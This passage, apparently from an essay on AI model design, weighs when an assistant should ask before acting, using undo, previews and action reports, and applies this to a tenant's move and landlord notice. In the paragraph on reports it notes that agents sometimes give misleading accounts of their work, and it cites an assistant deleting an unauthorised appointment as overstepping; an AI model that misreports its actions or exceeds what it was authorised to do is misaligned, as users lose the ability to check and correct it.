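The evidence for previewing an irreversible act is strongest for respecting what the user authorised, since nearly all the students who regretted delegating wanted a preview. A preview can prevent errors only if people read it closely, and most people in Yang's experiment who got an altered letter sent it anyway. It probably comes too late to make users feel much more like the author, since even being able to edit the draft made no reliable difference to people's sense of ownership in the postcard experiment.

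If the user can undo an action, the assistant has less reason to ask first, because an unwanted action does less harm if she notices it in time. Suppose, as before, that she loses two minutes if she undoes an unwanted action and 60 if she leaves it. If she notices 90 per cent of unwanted actions from the assistant's reports, she loses an average of 7.8 minutes per unwanted action. Asking first would then save only 0.07 minutes per action on average, even if she read every prompt carefully, so the assistant should act and report. If she notices only half, the average loss is 31 minutes, and asking is still worthwhile because it saves 0.28 minutes.

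Being able to undo an action does less for the other two aims. Deleting an appointment the user didn't authorise removes it from the calendar, but the assistant still overstepped. It is an open question whether people feel more like the author of an action because they could have undone it. Leaving the appointment in place could be a choice, like deliberately letting a veto window run out, but again only if she thought about it.

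Readable reports can prevent repeat errors and give the user a chance to repair the damage, but they can't prevent the first error. When an agent cancelled a subscription, one of Wheeler's respondents wanted only proof that it had done so, not an explanation. That is sensible, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. For the tenant, a useful report would contain the email itself, the time it was sent and what she can still do about it, since she would learn almost nothing from "Housing tasks completed".

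A report may also let the user adopt an action as her own afterwards. Wegner and Wheatley's theory allows for this, but no experiment has shown that reports from an AI have that effect.

For the move, the assistant should therefore first ask whether and when she wants to leave, because those decisions are hers. It can compare moving companies, fill in forms and put provisional dates in her calendar without asking, as long as it tells her what it did and she can change it. Before sending the notice to the landlord, it should show her the full text, tell her that the notice ends her lease, and wait for her answer.
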